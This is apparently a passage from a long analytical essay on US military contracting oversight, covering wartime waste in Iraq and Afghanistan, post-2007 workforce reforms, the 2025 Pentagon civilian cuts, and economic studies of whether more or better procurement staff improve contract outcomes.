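The Commission did not divide its estimate by cause or, as the construction magazine ENR pointed out, separate construction from other contracts. In remarks quoted by Truthout, the Commission's co-chair, Michael Thibault, listed eight sources of waste, including a lack of trained overseers in the field, poor decisions, vague requirements, unnecessary work and projects that nobody could sustain.

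The Commission put dollar figures on some of the losses it described, which give a rough idea of their relative size. The largest is the $3.3 billion that the Army lost by failing to make companies compete for work under LOGCAP. The Commission calculated this by applying the 9 percent that the Army saved in Afghanistan under the newer, competitive contract to the $36 billion it had spent under the old one. The Pentagon's fuel buyers also paid one company about $200 million more than a cost analysis could support, and its food supplier in Afghanistan was overpaid an estimated $124 million for airlift and packaging. A COR on a base could not have prevented any of these losses, because they came from purchasing decisions made in distant offices.

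On-site supervision mattered more in two other cases. At Joint Base Balad in Iraq, KBR's mechanics were busy for only 10 to 15 percent of their paid time, and the Commission estimated that almost $400 million was wasted on one category of labour. However, KBR had told low-level officials that its people were idle and the government did nothing about it, so another COR might only have reported the same thing again. At the new embassy in Baghdad, State's inspector general found extensive defects and recommended recovering $132 million from the builder.

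These examples total about $4.2 billion, less than a tenth of the midpoint of the Commission's estimate. The commissioners chose them as illustrations, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. At most, they suggest that weak on-site supervision accounted for part of the loss, but probably not most of it. Weak supervision could still have cost billions of dollars and caused harm that no waste estimate includes, such as a soldier falling from a guard tower.

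Good supervision can make a wasteful project look successful. Government Executive's *Panel finds contracting blunders hinder wartime operations* describes a $30 million dining facility at Camp Delta in Iraq. The Army ordered it using outdated paperwork, although workers had just renovated the existing one and most American troops were due to leave Iraq eight months after the new one opened. Alan Chvotkin, who represented contractors, correctly told Congress that this was government mismanagement rather than fraud. A diligent COR would have made sure the facility was well built, even though the Army did not need it.

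Other waste was visible only when many contracts were viewed together. Units across Afghanistan were leasing about 3,000 vehicles for $119 million a year, or roughly $40,000 each, through hundreds of small contracts. When the American headquarters finally added these up, it found that the government's own leasing agency could supply and maintain 1,000 vehicles for about $19 million.

### Whether supervision improved

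The Pentagon acted on parts of GAO's audit. By March 2013 the contracting command had 23 construction experts to help its CORs, a manager to coordinate them, and a website with checklists and lessons. By 2015 the Pentagon had added contract support to the courses that officers take during their careers. But it did not change the training for CORs in Afghanistan the way GAO had asked, and GAO closed that recommendation as not implemented.

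The 23 experts met a real need, but they arrived more than eleven years into the war. The command had hired them under contract, so someone on its own staff still had to judge whether their advice was good. There is no published comparison of buildings before and after the experts arrived, so it is hard to say how much they helped.

The longest record of results comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which Congress created in 2008 to do what SIGIR did for Iraq. SIGAR's *Department of Defense Reconstruction Projects* (2016) summarises 36 inspection reports from July 2009 to September 2015. According to The Fiscal Times' *US Taxpayers Paid Millions for Shoddy, Unsafe Buildings in Afghanistan* (2016), these covered 44 projects worth $1.1 billion, and 63 percent failed to meet the contract or its technical specifications. Some projects went well, including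 a medical clinic at Qala-i-Muslim in Kabul province. Inspectors rarely choose sites at random, so the failure rate for all buildings may have been lower. The figure also combines six years of inspections, so it doesn't show whether the later buildings were better.

The DoD Office of Inspector General found similar problems. Its *Military Construction in a Contingency Environment* (2015) brings together 11 reports issued between 2008 and early 2014 on construction contracts in both countries worth about $738 million. Recurring weaknesses included inadequate quality assurance and oversight.

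SIGAR's *Department of Defense* (2015) is more encouraging. It reports that the Pentagon had implemented 161 of the 196 SIGAR recommendations closed by then, or 82 percent. Inside Government Contracts (2015), a blog on procurement law, objected that SIGAR had not defined "implemented" and had given few details about whether the changes worked. The objection is sound, because GAO's recommendation on the number of contracts per COR also counts as implemented, yet a contracting officer today can still give one person fifteen contracts.

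SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) lists 1,327 instances of waste, fraud and abuse found over seventeen years. It puts the waste at $26 billion or more, about 18 percent of the $144.7 billion that Congress had appropriated for reconstruction by mid-2021. That is within the Commission's range of 15 to 29 percent, but the two figures don't confirm each other, because SIGAR added up cases it had identified while the Commission estimated a rate. The Commission's total also included Iraq and the cost of supplying American troops.

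SIGAR's performance audits and evaluations had also identified 1,911 weaknesses in how agencies controlled their programmes, in six categories that included oversight and monitoring. SIGAR concluded that the government had rarely monitored and evaluated its programmes well enough to understand their effects. The Pentagon gave CORs more help after 2011, but none of these records shows that they caught more defects as a result.

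SIGAR's leaders did not think better supervision would have saved the effort. Several former senior officials told them that its goals may never have been achievable. Gene Aloise, the acting inspector general, told reporters in December 2025 that corruption had been the biggest problem throughout the twenty years (Defense One, 2025).

In 2011 the Commission on Wartime Contracting asked Congress for a permanent inspector general for contingency operations, because the offices for Iraq and Afghanistan were temporary. The Afghanistan office, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), closed on 31 January 2026, and its website is no longer active. The Modern War Institute at West Point keeps a copy of SIGAR's final report.

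## Rebuilding the contracting workforce after 2007 and cutting it in 2025

In October 2007, the Gansler Commission told the Army how to fix the problems that GAO's auditors later saw CORs struggling with in Afghanistan. *DoD reforms parallel Gansler Commission findings* (Lee, 2010) lists the commission's recommendations: raise the number and standing of contracting staff, restore clear responsibility for managing contracts, provide training and tools, and get help from Congress. In October 2008, the Pentagon gave the commissioners a scorecard of its progress and held a closing meeting. But in September 2010, Gansler reviewed the recommendations again for the Commission on Wartime Contracting and said that the Army had "not yet positioned itself for success".

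### Two new commands

The Army acted fastest on organisation. It set up the Army Contracting Command provisionally in early 2008 and formally that October. One of its subordinate commands, the Expeditionary Contracting Command, was meant to organise and train contracting soldiers before a war began.

The Army was slow to fill its new contracting units. At a hearing in April 2008, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Contingency Contracting* (2009), Jeffrey Parsons said the Army was starting to fill four contracting brigades, six battalions and 121 four-person teams. Representative Duncan Hunter pointed out that each brigade had only 19 people, while an ordinary one has thousands. He added that the committee had voted for a similar corps in 2005 and that the Pentagon had fought it. He worried that the military loses such skills after every war, as the peacetime bureaucracy absorbs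 them.

The Expeditionary Contracting Command eventually controlled nine brigades and sent teams to Haiti after the 2010 earthquake and to West Africa during the Ebola epidemic of 2014. By then the Army was also placing contracting soldiers in offices in the United States so that they could practise between deployments, according to the U.S. Army's *ACC integrates contracting Soldiers into stateside operations*. In October 2014 the Army merged the command's headquarters staff with that of the Army Contracting Command to meet a target for shrinking headquarters, and on 1 October 2017 it discontinued the expeditionary command.

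The U.S. Army (2017) gave its reasons as a simpler chain of command for the brigades and a more efficient staff. Hylton (2017), in *Expeditionary Contracting Command Cases Colors*, quotes Major General James Simpson's assurance that "expeditionary contracting isn't going away". The brigades remained and nobody had to move, so the loss was much smaller than Hunter had feared. But the Army no longer had a headquarters whose only job was contracting overseas.

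### Generals for contracting

Gansler cared most about having generals in contracting. In the 1990s the Army had five contracting posts for generals and joint organisations had four. By 2007 the Army had none and joint organisations had one. He believed the Army would keep treating contracting as a side issue until contracting had someone of equal rank to argue with the operational commanders. He also blamed the lack of generals for the Army staff's failure to approve enough contracting posts.

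Congress created ten new posts for generals and admirals, five in the Army and five in joint organisations. By September 2010 the services had filled four of the joint posts, but the Army had filled only two of its own, both with one-star generals. A civilian still ran the Army Contracting Command, which the Army had designed to be led by a two-star general. Simpson, who commanded it in 2017, was a two-star general. Gansler noticed that Congress had reserved the posts for "acquisition" rather than contracting, so the Army could one day give them to managers of weapons programmes.

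### More staff

The commission recommended 1,400 more contracting staff for the Army, 400 of them military. The Army estimated in its own analysis that it needed 617 more military and 1,635 more civilian staff (Nextgov, 2009). In April 2010, however, it described a five-year plan to add 1,650, about three-quarters of its estimate a year earlier.

In September 2010 the Army was filling 80 percent of its posts in the joint command that ran contracting for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, even after the Pentagon had lowered the Army's quota. The Air Force and the Navy were filling all of theirs. Few civilians volunteered to go. The commission had wanted them to receive tax-free pay in combat zones, as soldiers did, but the White House budget office would not send the proposal to Congress, partly because it saw no proof that civilians needed the incentive. When Gansler last heard about a Pentagon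 programme for deploying civilians, it had filled one position.

Some members of Congress doubted that more people were the answer. At the 2008 hearing, the committee's chairman, Ike Skelton, admitted that Congress had cut the acquisition workforce too much in the 1990s. Hunter replied that the Pentagon had once employed more than 300,000 "shoppers", that a workforce the size of the Marine Corps was plenty, and that the bribery in Kuwait was not "a function of too few people". He was largely right about Cockerham's bribery. But the Kuwait office had also left a huge backlog of contracts to close out, and an office that small would have struggled to clear it even if everyone there had been honest.

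### DCMA and the CORs

The commission wanted the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) to manage the Army's service contracts as well as its weapons contracts, with 583 more staff. John Young, the Pentagon's top acquisition official, told the committee that a funding request would let the agency hire more people for the wars, but in his written testimony he mentioned "alternative approaches" to the 583 posts. The Pentagon then settled on a nearly opposite plan, under which the Army would take over contract administration in war zones in 2012. The Army later decided it would not have enough people until 2015, so DCMA kept the work in the meantime.

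DCMA did grow for a while. In fiscal year 2023 it planned to cut 231 civilian posts, or 2.2 percent, according to GAO, which implies that it had about 10,500 the year before. The commission would have given it close to that number by adding 583 to the 9,899 civilians it had in 2007, but the growth came some fifteen years later. (The two totals are not quite comparable, since one counts full-time posts and the other counts people.) By September 2025 DCMA was down to 9,471 civilians, fewer than in 2007, when the commission called it too small.

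Gansler credited the department with training CORs and choosing more of them before their units deployed. He still worried about turnover, and about units taking their technical knowledge with them when they left Iraq while the contracts stayed. He suggested using reservists for continuity. The Pentagon's 2015 and 2026 rules on CORs still set no limit on how many contracts one person may monitor.

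The commission's request for tools was easier to meet. The Pentagon issued its first handbook for contracting officers in war zones, and Gansler praised newer software that helped units write requirements and reduced cash payments.

### The workforce fund and the counts

Congress had already created the Defense Acquisition Workforce Development Fund in the defence act for fiscal year 2008, to give the acquisition workforce the capacity, "in both personnel and skills", to do its job and oversee contractors. Each year the Pentagon had to credit the fund with an amount that Congress set, though the defence secretary could reduce it to a minimum level. In fiscal year 2015 the required amount was $700 million and the Pentagon credited $560 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Defense Acquisition Workforce* (2016). Of the fund's spending that year, 54 percent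 went to recruitment, including 799 new staff, and 39 percent to training.

In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that the workforce would grow by 20,000, from about 127,000 to 147,000 by 2015. The Department of Defense planned to fill about half of the new posts by having its own employees take over work that contractors had been doing for its buying offices. The amount of that work may not have changed much, but the people doing it would now answer to the department.

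The Pentagon beat its target. Its count of the acquisition workforce rose from 125,879 people in 2008 to 156,457 at the end of 2015, and peaked at 187,232 in its report to Congress for fiscal year 2021. By the end of fiscal year 2022 the count was 159,120, the latest total in the Defense Acquisition University's *Department of Defense Acquisition Workforce Development Account FY 2022 Annual Report* (2023). At least part of that drop of about 28,000 occurred because the Pentagon reviewed every position and stopped counting those that were not mainly about acquisition. The 2008 count used the older, looser definition, so the growth of 26 percent between 2008 and 2022 probably understates the real increase. But some of the rise to 187,232 may have come from relabelling existing jobs.

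The fund, since renamed an account, paid for a shrinking share of the hiring. After a Pentagon review in 2019, it paid to hire only student interns, including 125 in fiscal year 2022. The defence agencies and the university had $85.6 million that year, a third of which Congress had set aside for teaching staff about artificial intelligence. By then the Army, Navy and Air Force were receiving their shares separately, so this sum can't be compared directly with the $560 million of 2015.

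### Did the numbers become skill?

In 2007 just over half of the Army's contracting staff held the certification for their posts. By the end of 2015 the Pentagon reported that more than 96 percent of its whole acquisition workforce met the requirements, and 83 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. That is an improvement in offices where people had been learning on the job.

Certification mainly measures courses taken and time on the job. A mid-level contract administrator at DCMA, for example, needed nine courses and two years' experience. New hires had 24 months after starting the job to qualify, so the 96 percent may include people who had not finished. Meeting those requirements would not show whether someone could spot a cracked weld or an ungrounded pump.

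The training figures have the same weakness. The university and the defence agencies counted 709,543 training activities in fiscal year 2022, and 95 percent were places in continuing education or general courses. Only 1,865, about a quarter of one percent, were for production, quality and manufacturing, the field where most of the government's factory inspectors work. Other courses may also have helped inspectors, but the total is a poor measure of how many people can now judge a contractor's work.

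Much of the weakness in the two wars also involved people the Pentagon didn't count in its acquisition workforce. Most CORs had other main jobs. The Congressional Research Service noted that many of the people who write requirements aren't counted either, such as a soldier who orders a dining hall without a kitchen. When GAO interviewed CORs in Afghanistan, the workforce had been growing for about two years, but contracting officers were still too busy to teach the CORs about their contracts.

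The Congressional Research Service found that the workforce shrank between 2001 and 2008 while spending rose, and grew between 2008 and 2015 while spending fell. The new contracting staff were gaining their first years of experience as the wars wound down. In 2017, at the ceremony that closed the Expeditionary Contracting Command, its last head, Brigadier General Paul Pardew, said, probably correctly, that his people were "generationally better" than those of ten years before.

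### The freeze and the resignations of 2025

On 28 January 2025 the federal personnel office emailed government employees an offer. Anyone who replied with the word "Resign" could stop working and, in most cases, stay on paid leave until 30 September. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth froze civilian hiring on 28 February and made a second, similar offer in late March. He said he wanted to streamline the workforce and make the government more efficient. Eligible employees could retire early under either offer.

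The Pentagon's civilian workforce fell 9.9 percent, from 793,155 on 1 January 2025 to 714,780 a year later, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). A separate GAO report, described by DefenseScoop (2026), put the loss at 82,940, or 10.7 percent. GAO's reports differ in which employees they count, such as people on unpaid leave. More than 40,000 of the departures were recorded in a single month, when the paid leave ended.

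The hiring freeze reduced the Pentagon's civilian workforce more than the resignations did, though the resignations drew most of the attention. The Pentagon hired about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years, while departures were only about 19,300 above normal. About 14,400 fewer people than usual left between January and August, because some were waiting for the resignation offer to take effect, and 33,800 more than usual left between September and December. Together, the drop in hiring and the extra departures almost exactly equal the Pentagon's total loss, and the drop in hiring accounts for three-quarters of it.

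A hiring freeze is a poor way to choose which jobs to give up, because it leaves posts empty wherever someone happens to leave. Hegseth allowed exemptions for national security and other priorities. Between March and August 2025, the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks companies' bills, repeatedly asked for an exemption to hire 40 auditors and warned that disrupted audits could lead to financial losses. It eventually got permission to hire. It also exempted its auditors from the first resignation offer. For the second offer, Hegseth's office said exemptions should be rare. The agency did not request one because auditors made up too much of its staff for their exemption to count as rare.

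GAO did not include DCMA among the twelve organisations whose 2025 cuts it examined, and its count of 9,471 DCMA civilians predates the October departures. In June 2026, DCMA (2026) gave its workforce as about 9,400, including military personnel. That figure is rounded and comes from a press notice, but it suggests a further loss.

More is known about the Space Force, which buys satellites. In 2025 it lost about 14 percent of its civilians, roughly 780 people, according to the Air Force Times' *Space Force must continue to rebuild civilian personnel staff after cuts*. Its chief, General Chance Saltzman, said the cuts would reduce the number of acquisition professionals in particular, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Losing 14 Percent of Civilian Workers*.

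### The missing analysis

Since 2021 the law has barred the Pentagon from reducing its planned civilian workforce without analysing the effect on seven factors, including workload, readiness and cost. Pentagon officials told GAO that this requirement applied to the resignation offers but not to the hiring freeze. By their reading, the law applied to about a quarter of the loss, if the arithmetic above is right.

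The analysis was patchy even for the resignations. Instructions for the first offer did not mention the law, and the Army's instructions for the second did not explain how or when to do the analysis. Navy officials believed they had documents covering all seven elements but could not produce them. The Navy also had to abolish one position for every person who applied to leave, including applicants it had turned down. About 550 Army employees counted as applicants said they had never applied, and officials suspected the count included questions and out-of-office replies.

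Nine of the twelve organisations told GAO that the cuts had caused problems such as strained capacity, and eight reported measurable benefits. The Defense Logistics Agency, for example, said it had automated some personnel work and cut manual tasks by 30 percent. The Pentagon had no plan to collect lessons from these experiences, so GAO recommended in May 2026 that it make one. The department agreed, though Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026) reported no indication that it would act. A Pentagon official said the department was "actively evaluating the findings", according to the Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (2026).

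GAO has limited means of getting departments to act on its views. Russ Vought, the White House budget director, said in September 2025 that the agency "shouldn't exist", and in March 2026 he reminded departments that its views were not binding. Congress did act on one gap by requiring, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, analysis before any cut of 50 or more civilians outside the normal budget process.

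### The operational test office

Hegseth also cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983. The director oversees trials of new weapons in realistic conditions and reports the results to lawmakers. The military services that buy the weapons run most of the trials, and the director's staff, called action officers, follow each programme and judge whether the testing is good enough.

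On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, keep only one senior executive and end its contractor support within seven days. Of the 126 posts, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October. It was authorised 45 posts by September and still had 45 in January 2026.

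The recovery was uneven across the units listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cyber team fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine, while the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and had recovered only to five.

The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. Some of the 92 had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed its oversight. GAO did not say how many fell into each group, so it is unclear how many the office dropped because it lacked the staff to oversee them.

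Before the order there were about two programmes for every authorised post, and in January 2026 there were almost four. If the list of programmes had not been shortened, there would have been almost six. These ratios include administrative staff and exclude military staff, so they understate how many programmes an action officer has to follow, but they show the direction of the change.

Of the three factors of oversight capacity, the cuts reduced inspection first. Action officers had more programmes each, and they lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. The cuts also reduced recognition. Officers told GAO that they were covering kinds of weapon they did not know, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. A ship expert who takes over a radar jammer is somewhat like the infantryman who accepted block walls with holes in them,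 though the expert has far more training and has test results to read.

Correction may have suffered too, because the office lost its senior deputies. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) explains that their rank had given them roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. The office then added the deputies' duties to the existing work of lower-grade action officers. A major who thinks a weapon is not ready needs someone who can say so to a general, and Gansler had made the same argument about contracting. The director told GAO that he was trying to make the deputies' jobs supervisory again, although at a grade below the old rank.

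A growing number of weapons also fall outside the office's legal remit because the services can use the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that skips many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 such projects, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more. Action officers feared that the services could choose the fast route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

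### Speed, savings and duplication

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the test office, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. That is more than $3 million for each of the 96 abolished posts, so nearly all of the saving would have to come from other cuts, presumably to the contractors who did analysis for the office.

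His larger argument was about speed. In November 2025, announcing an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers can die waiting for a weapon, as well as from a defective one. Hunter had given an example of faster buying at the 2008 hearing. When roadside bombs were killing troops in Iraq, Congress let the defence secretary waive every purchasing rule for equipment that would prevent casualties, and the first portable jammers for soldiers on foot went from research to delivery in 70 days.

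Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging" and said a skeleton crew could not adequately oversee critical programmes. GAO warned more narrowly that troops might receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. If the test office has documented that a jammer fails in the heat, a commander can still decide to take it and plan around the heat. Someone who favours fast delivery can therefore still want the tests, as long as they don't hold up the weapon.

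It is harder to tell from outside whether the office's work duplicated the services' own testing, though some of it probably did. But the department raised the number of posts by half within months of the order, which suggests that 30 was too few even for the functions it wanted to keep. GAO reported in June 2026 that the office was only then analysing its workforce and workload, in response to a congressional inquiry. The office had also missed the deadline for a report Congress had requested on how the reorganisation affected testing.

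GAO found no case of a defective weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. It made no formal recommendations but asked lawmakers to consider whether the law should require oversight of fast-route projects.

### How the cuts compare with the 1990s

The cuts of the 1990s went much deeper. Between fiscal years 1989 and 1999 the acquisition workforce fell by nearly half, to 124,000, and in the years of mandatory cuts it lost between 15,000 and 25,000 people annually. The 9.9 percent fall in 2025 covers all Pentagon civilians, including teachers and nurses, so it does not show how many buyers left. If civilian acquisition staff left at the same rate, and still made up about nine-tenths of the acquisition workforce, as in 2015, the loss would be around 14,000. That is close to the smallest annual cut of the late 1990s, but the 1990s cuts went on for a decade and this estimate covers one year.

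Officials who cut acquisition staff in the 1990s expected less work. But GAO reported in 2009 that the Pentagon's yearly spending on goods and services had more than doubled between 2001 and 2008, to $388 billion, while the number of acquisition staff had hardly changed. In 2025, by contrast, the Pentagon cut staff when it was already trying to buy more quickly. Faster buying may need less paperwork, but it leaves less time to find problems before delivery, so it probably needs people who are better at finding them.

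The 2025 cuts could also damage the workforce's age structure much as the 1990s cuts did. Those cuts left a shortage of people in early and mid-career, which the Pentagon spent years and much of the workforce fund correcting. A hiring freeze keeps young people out, and early retirement removes experienced people. The Pentagon could repair the damage from one year of this, especially if it lifts the freeze for the jobs it most needs to fill, but several years would produce the same shortage.

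The known effects so far are modest. Lawyers for defence companies have warned that contract awards and payments may slow, according to Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026), and officials from several organisations mentioned lost institutional knowledge. Modest effects are about what one would expect after a year, because the damage from the 1990s cuts became obvious only when a war multiplied the number of contracts. The clearest sign of regret is that the Space Force obtained waivers from Hegseth's office to hire replacements and, in some cases, rehire people who had left, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Purdy* reported.

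## Whether more and better supervisors improve results: evidence from procurement data

The Space Force's rehiring suggests that its leaders missed the people who had left, but it doesn't show how much those people had contributed. The cases from the two wars can't show this either, because investigators went to Abu Ghraib, Kuwait and Ryan Maseth's building because something had gone wrong. They would have had no such reason to visit an understaffed office whose contracts turned out well. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing many thousands of contracts, most of them unremarkable, across offices with different staff.

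Agencies with difficult purchases tend to employ more and better buyers, so simply comparing agencies can mislead. Between 2010 and 2015, NASA employees rated their own units' work more highly than Justice Department employees rated theirs, but NASA's contracts ran further over budget. Researchers therefore look for events that change an office's staff for reasons unrelated to what it is buying.

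### Retirements and workload

Patrick Warren, an economist at Clemson University, used retirements to study the effects of contracting officers' workload. American civil servants often retire once they qualify for a full pension, so an office can lose contracting officers even when its purchases have become no easier or harder. Warren's *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms* (2014) covers 150,000 contracts from 85 civilian offices over 11 years. An earlier version, Warren and Huff's *Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms* (2012), has separate results for the Pentagon.

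Warren reasoned that a busy officer writes a contract that covers fewer of the things that could go wrong. When a problem arises that the contract doesn't cover, the two sides have to renegotiate, which is hard with a fixed price. Warren therefore expected busy officers to make more use of cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government repays a contractor's allowable costs instead of paying a price set in advance (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Warren also expected them to hold fewer open competitions, because the lowest bidder for a vaguely described job may not be the cheapest once the job changes.

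The results mostly fit this account. In the civilian offices, a 10 percent increase in contracting officers raised the share of contracts open to all bidders by about 4 percentage points, from a base of 43 percent. It also cut the early termination rate by 0.4 points, a large effect when fewer than 1 percent of contracts are terminated early. For services, it lowered the chance of a substantive change to the contract by about 2.5 points, from a base of 43 percent, although this estimate is less certain.

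The estimated saving is even less certain. Warren and Huff put it at 2 to 4 percent of a contract's final cost, but the estimates that use retirements have a margin of error wide enough to include a cost increase. In their illustration, which uses the low end of that range, an average office that hired 44 more officers would save about $88 million over the 11 years and spend about $73 million employing them. If the true effect were a fifth smaller, the new officers would cost more than they saved.

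Warren also measured what happened to contracts, not whether the government got good work. He counted using an option already in the original contract as a substantive change, though it is no sign of failure. Retirements also reduce experience as well as the number of officers. He adjusted for this by including the share of officers with long service, and found that offices with a larger share of officers with over 20 years' service also ran more open competitions and terminated fewer contracts. That comparison is weaker evidence because it has no source of chance variation of its own.

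*Workload and R&D procurement* (2022) examines research contracts at the Air Force Research Laboratory, where purchases are much harder to specify than most. Contracts produced more patents when the officers handling them had lighter workloads. Patents are a more direct measure of results than contract modifications, though many never lead to anything a pilot can use.

### Competence and deaths in the office

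Warren studied the number of buyers. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) tried to measure their quality. It matched 122,533 federal contracts for services and construction, from 2010 to 2015, with a yearly survey of government employees. Staff at 96 bureaus (the agencies' subdivisions) rated "the overall quality of work done by your work unit" on a five-point scale. Most of these staff did not work on contracts, so their ratings describe how well the whole bureau worked.

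To separate the effect of competence from the difficulty of the work, the researchers used employee deaths. They checked whether a bureau employee aged 49 or younger who earned at least $50,000 had died, and whether any of the bureau's white-collar staff had died in the state where the contract was being carried out. Such deaths are rarely predictable, and the survey scores were lower where they had occurred.

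Raising a bureau's competence by one standard deviation, roughly from average to better than five-sixths of bureaus, cut delays by 23 percent, cost overruns by 29 percent, and the number of renegotiations by half. If every bureau had matched the one at the 90th percentile, NASA's John Glenn Research Center, overruns would have been $2.6 billion a year lower, about a third of all the overruns in the data.

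These effects look too large to take at face value. The estimated effect on costs is about seven times as large as in a simple comparison that doesn't use deaths. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each bureau only with itself in other years. They attribute this to how little competence changes within a bureau over six years.

Deaths are also an imperfect way to isolate the effect of competence. A death leaves a vacancy, so some of what the study credits to competence may come from having fewer staff. A bureau with thousands of employees also loses someone almost every year. About nine in ten contracts came from a bureau that had lost a younger, well-paid employee that year, so the test partly compares large bureaus with small ones. The main estimates adjust for how much a bureau buys but not for how many people it employs. Better offices plausibly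 still get better results, though probably by less than the study estimates.

Two of the more detailed findings are relevant to the wartime cases. Deaths while the purchase was being designed did more damage than deaths while the contractor was working, which fits the case of the Afghan dining facility whose statement of work left out the kitchen. Competence also had a stronger effect in bureaus that bought more complex things.

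The researchers then asked what makes a bureau competent. Staff ratings of how well colleagues cooperated accounted for 83 percent of the differences in competence between bureaus, more than ratings of skills or incentives did. But the same people answered all the questions, and those who like their colleagues may rate everything else generously too. Still, complex purchases require engineers, lawyers and contracting staff to work together, and Decarolis and colleagues concluded that certifying individual officers may not be enough. The Pentagon had certified nearly all of its acquisition workforce by 2015.

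### Individual buyers in Russia

For standard goods, researchers can compare prices instead of relying on surveys. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) compared what Russian public bodies paid in 16 million purchases. They attributed 39 percent of the variation in price for narrowly defined items to the officials and organisations doing the buying. Buyers who paid less also did better on measures of quality, so they were not simply buying worse goods.

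The 39 percent figure should be treated with some caution, because Best and colleagues put the share at 60 percent in a 2016–17 version of the paper. The method also attributes lasting price differences to the buyer without explaining them, so it can't show whether training would get a buyer who pays high prices to pay less. And price is a useful measure for purchases like boxes of paper, but not for interrogations or police training.

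Their other main result is that a preference for domestic suppliers improved purchasing substantially, but only when ineffective officials applied it. A rule can sometimes make up for poor judgement while adding little for a buyer who already chooses well. In Baghdad, for example, a rule to close any shower that gave someone a shock would have made up for poor judgement.

### Extra checks above $150,000

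The main evidence against more oversight comes from *Oversight and Efficiency in Public Projects* (Calvo, Cui and Serpa, 2019), which covers 262,857 projects from 71 federal agencies. It uses a rule that requires officials to actively supervise a contractor's operations when the budget is above a cutoff. Officials waive most of these checks below the cutoff, which was $150,000 according to Delve's *Optimizing oversight for improved project delivery*, published by McGill University, where Serpa teaches.

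A $149,000 project should be much like a $151,000 one, so a sudden difference in results at the cutoff probably comes from the rule. Projects just above the cutoff had delays 6.1 to 13.8 percent longer and cost overruns 1.4 to 1.6 percent larger. The checks did the most harm when the contractor was new to public projects, when the work relied more on labour than on machines, or when the contract paid a fixed fee with performance incentives. They did little harm, and sometimes helped, when the contractor was experienced, the work relied on machines, or the government paid for time and materials.

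Warren and Huff describe the same $150,000 cutoff as the limit for simplified purchasing procedures and for orders reserved for small businesses, so some of the extra delay may come from how officials chose the contractor or which companies could compete. The design also depends on officials not trimming budgets to stay under the cutoff. The estimate applies to jobs of about $150,000, not to a hospital or a LOGCAP order.

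A larger problem is that delays and cost overruns don't reliably measure the quality of the work. If an inspector makes a builder redo cracked welds, the project is recorded as late and may cost more, though it would have finished on time if nobody had noticed them. The Army needed a second contract to make its botched latrine unit in Afghanistan usable, so anyone looking only at overruns on the first contract could miss the failure.

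A randomised trial in Peru produced a more favourable result for oversight. Lagunes (2017) sent letters to half of 200 district governments, warning that a civil society group, supported by the national anti-corruption agency, was monitoring particular construction projects. Those projects cost substantially less. Completion rates were similar, at 85 percent in the monitored districts and 87 percent in the others, according to EGAP's *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru*.

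The letters gave officials no new forms to fill in and only led them to expect that someone might check their work. This is an easy way to discourage padded bills, and it might have worried Cockerham in Kuwait. It would not have helped a COR who couldn't recognise a bad weld, and completion rates don't measure whether the buildings were sound.

### Skill, staff numbers and paperwork

The American results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different changes. Warren studied having more officers for the same contracts, Decarolis and colleagues studied better offices, and Calvo and colleagues studied extra procedure for an individual project. Adding a check without adding staff increases officers' workload, and Warren found that a higher workload leads to worse contracts. Having more officers and requiring fewer checks could both improve results.

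Staff numbers mainly affect two of the three factors in oversight capacity, inspection and correction, while skill affects the third, recognition. Paperwork can support any of the three or none, so an agency can easily mistake added forms for added supervision. DynCorp's timecards let auditors find payroll errors years later, but State's COR could tick yes on his checklist without checking the labour rates.

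Heavy monitoring can also hinder competent people. Decarolis and colleagues cite Rasul and Rogger's study of public projects in Nigeria, which found that agencies that gave their officials more autonomy completed more projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. This is a correlation, and agencies may have tightened monitoring because projects were already failing. The American study found no clear harm from incentives.

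These findings give some support to Hegseth's argument for less review, but dropping a check saves officers' time only if the officers are still there, and his department cut staff as well as review. Replacing skilled staff also takes far longer than rewriting a procedure. Tillipman and Schooner, who study procurement law, write that reviewers found an acute shortage of mid-career buyers less than a decade after an earlier period of reform. The deaths study suggests that such people matter a lot, because losing better-paid staff under 50 had the largest effects.

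### From peacetime purchases to war zones

Most of this evidence comes from simple purchases in peacetime. The median contract in the deaths study was worth $87,000, and 85 percent of the contracts in Warren's civilian sample had a firm fixed price. Most estimates describe fairly small differences between offices, such as 10 percent more staff. In Kuwait, by contrast, the money each employee committed roughly quadrupled in four years. If Warren's low-end estimate held over such a range, contracts would cost about a third more when an office had a quarter of the staff it needed, but his data include no change that large.

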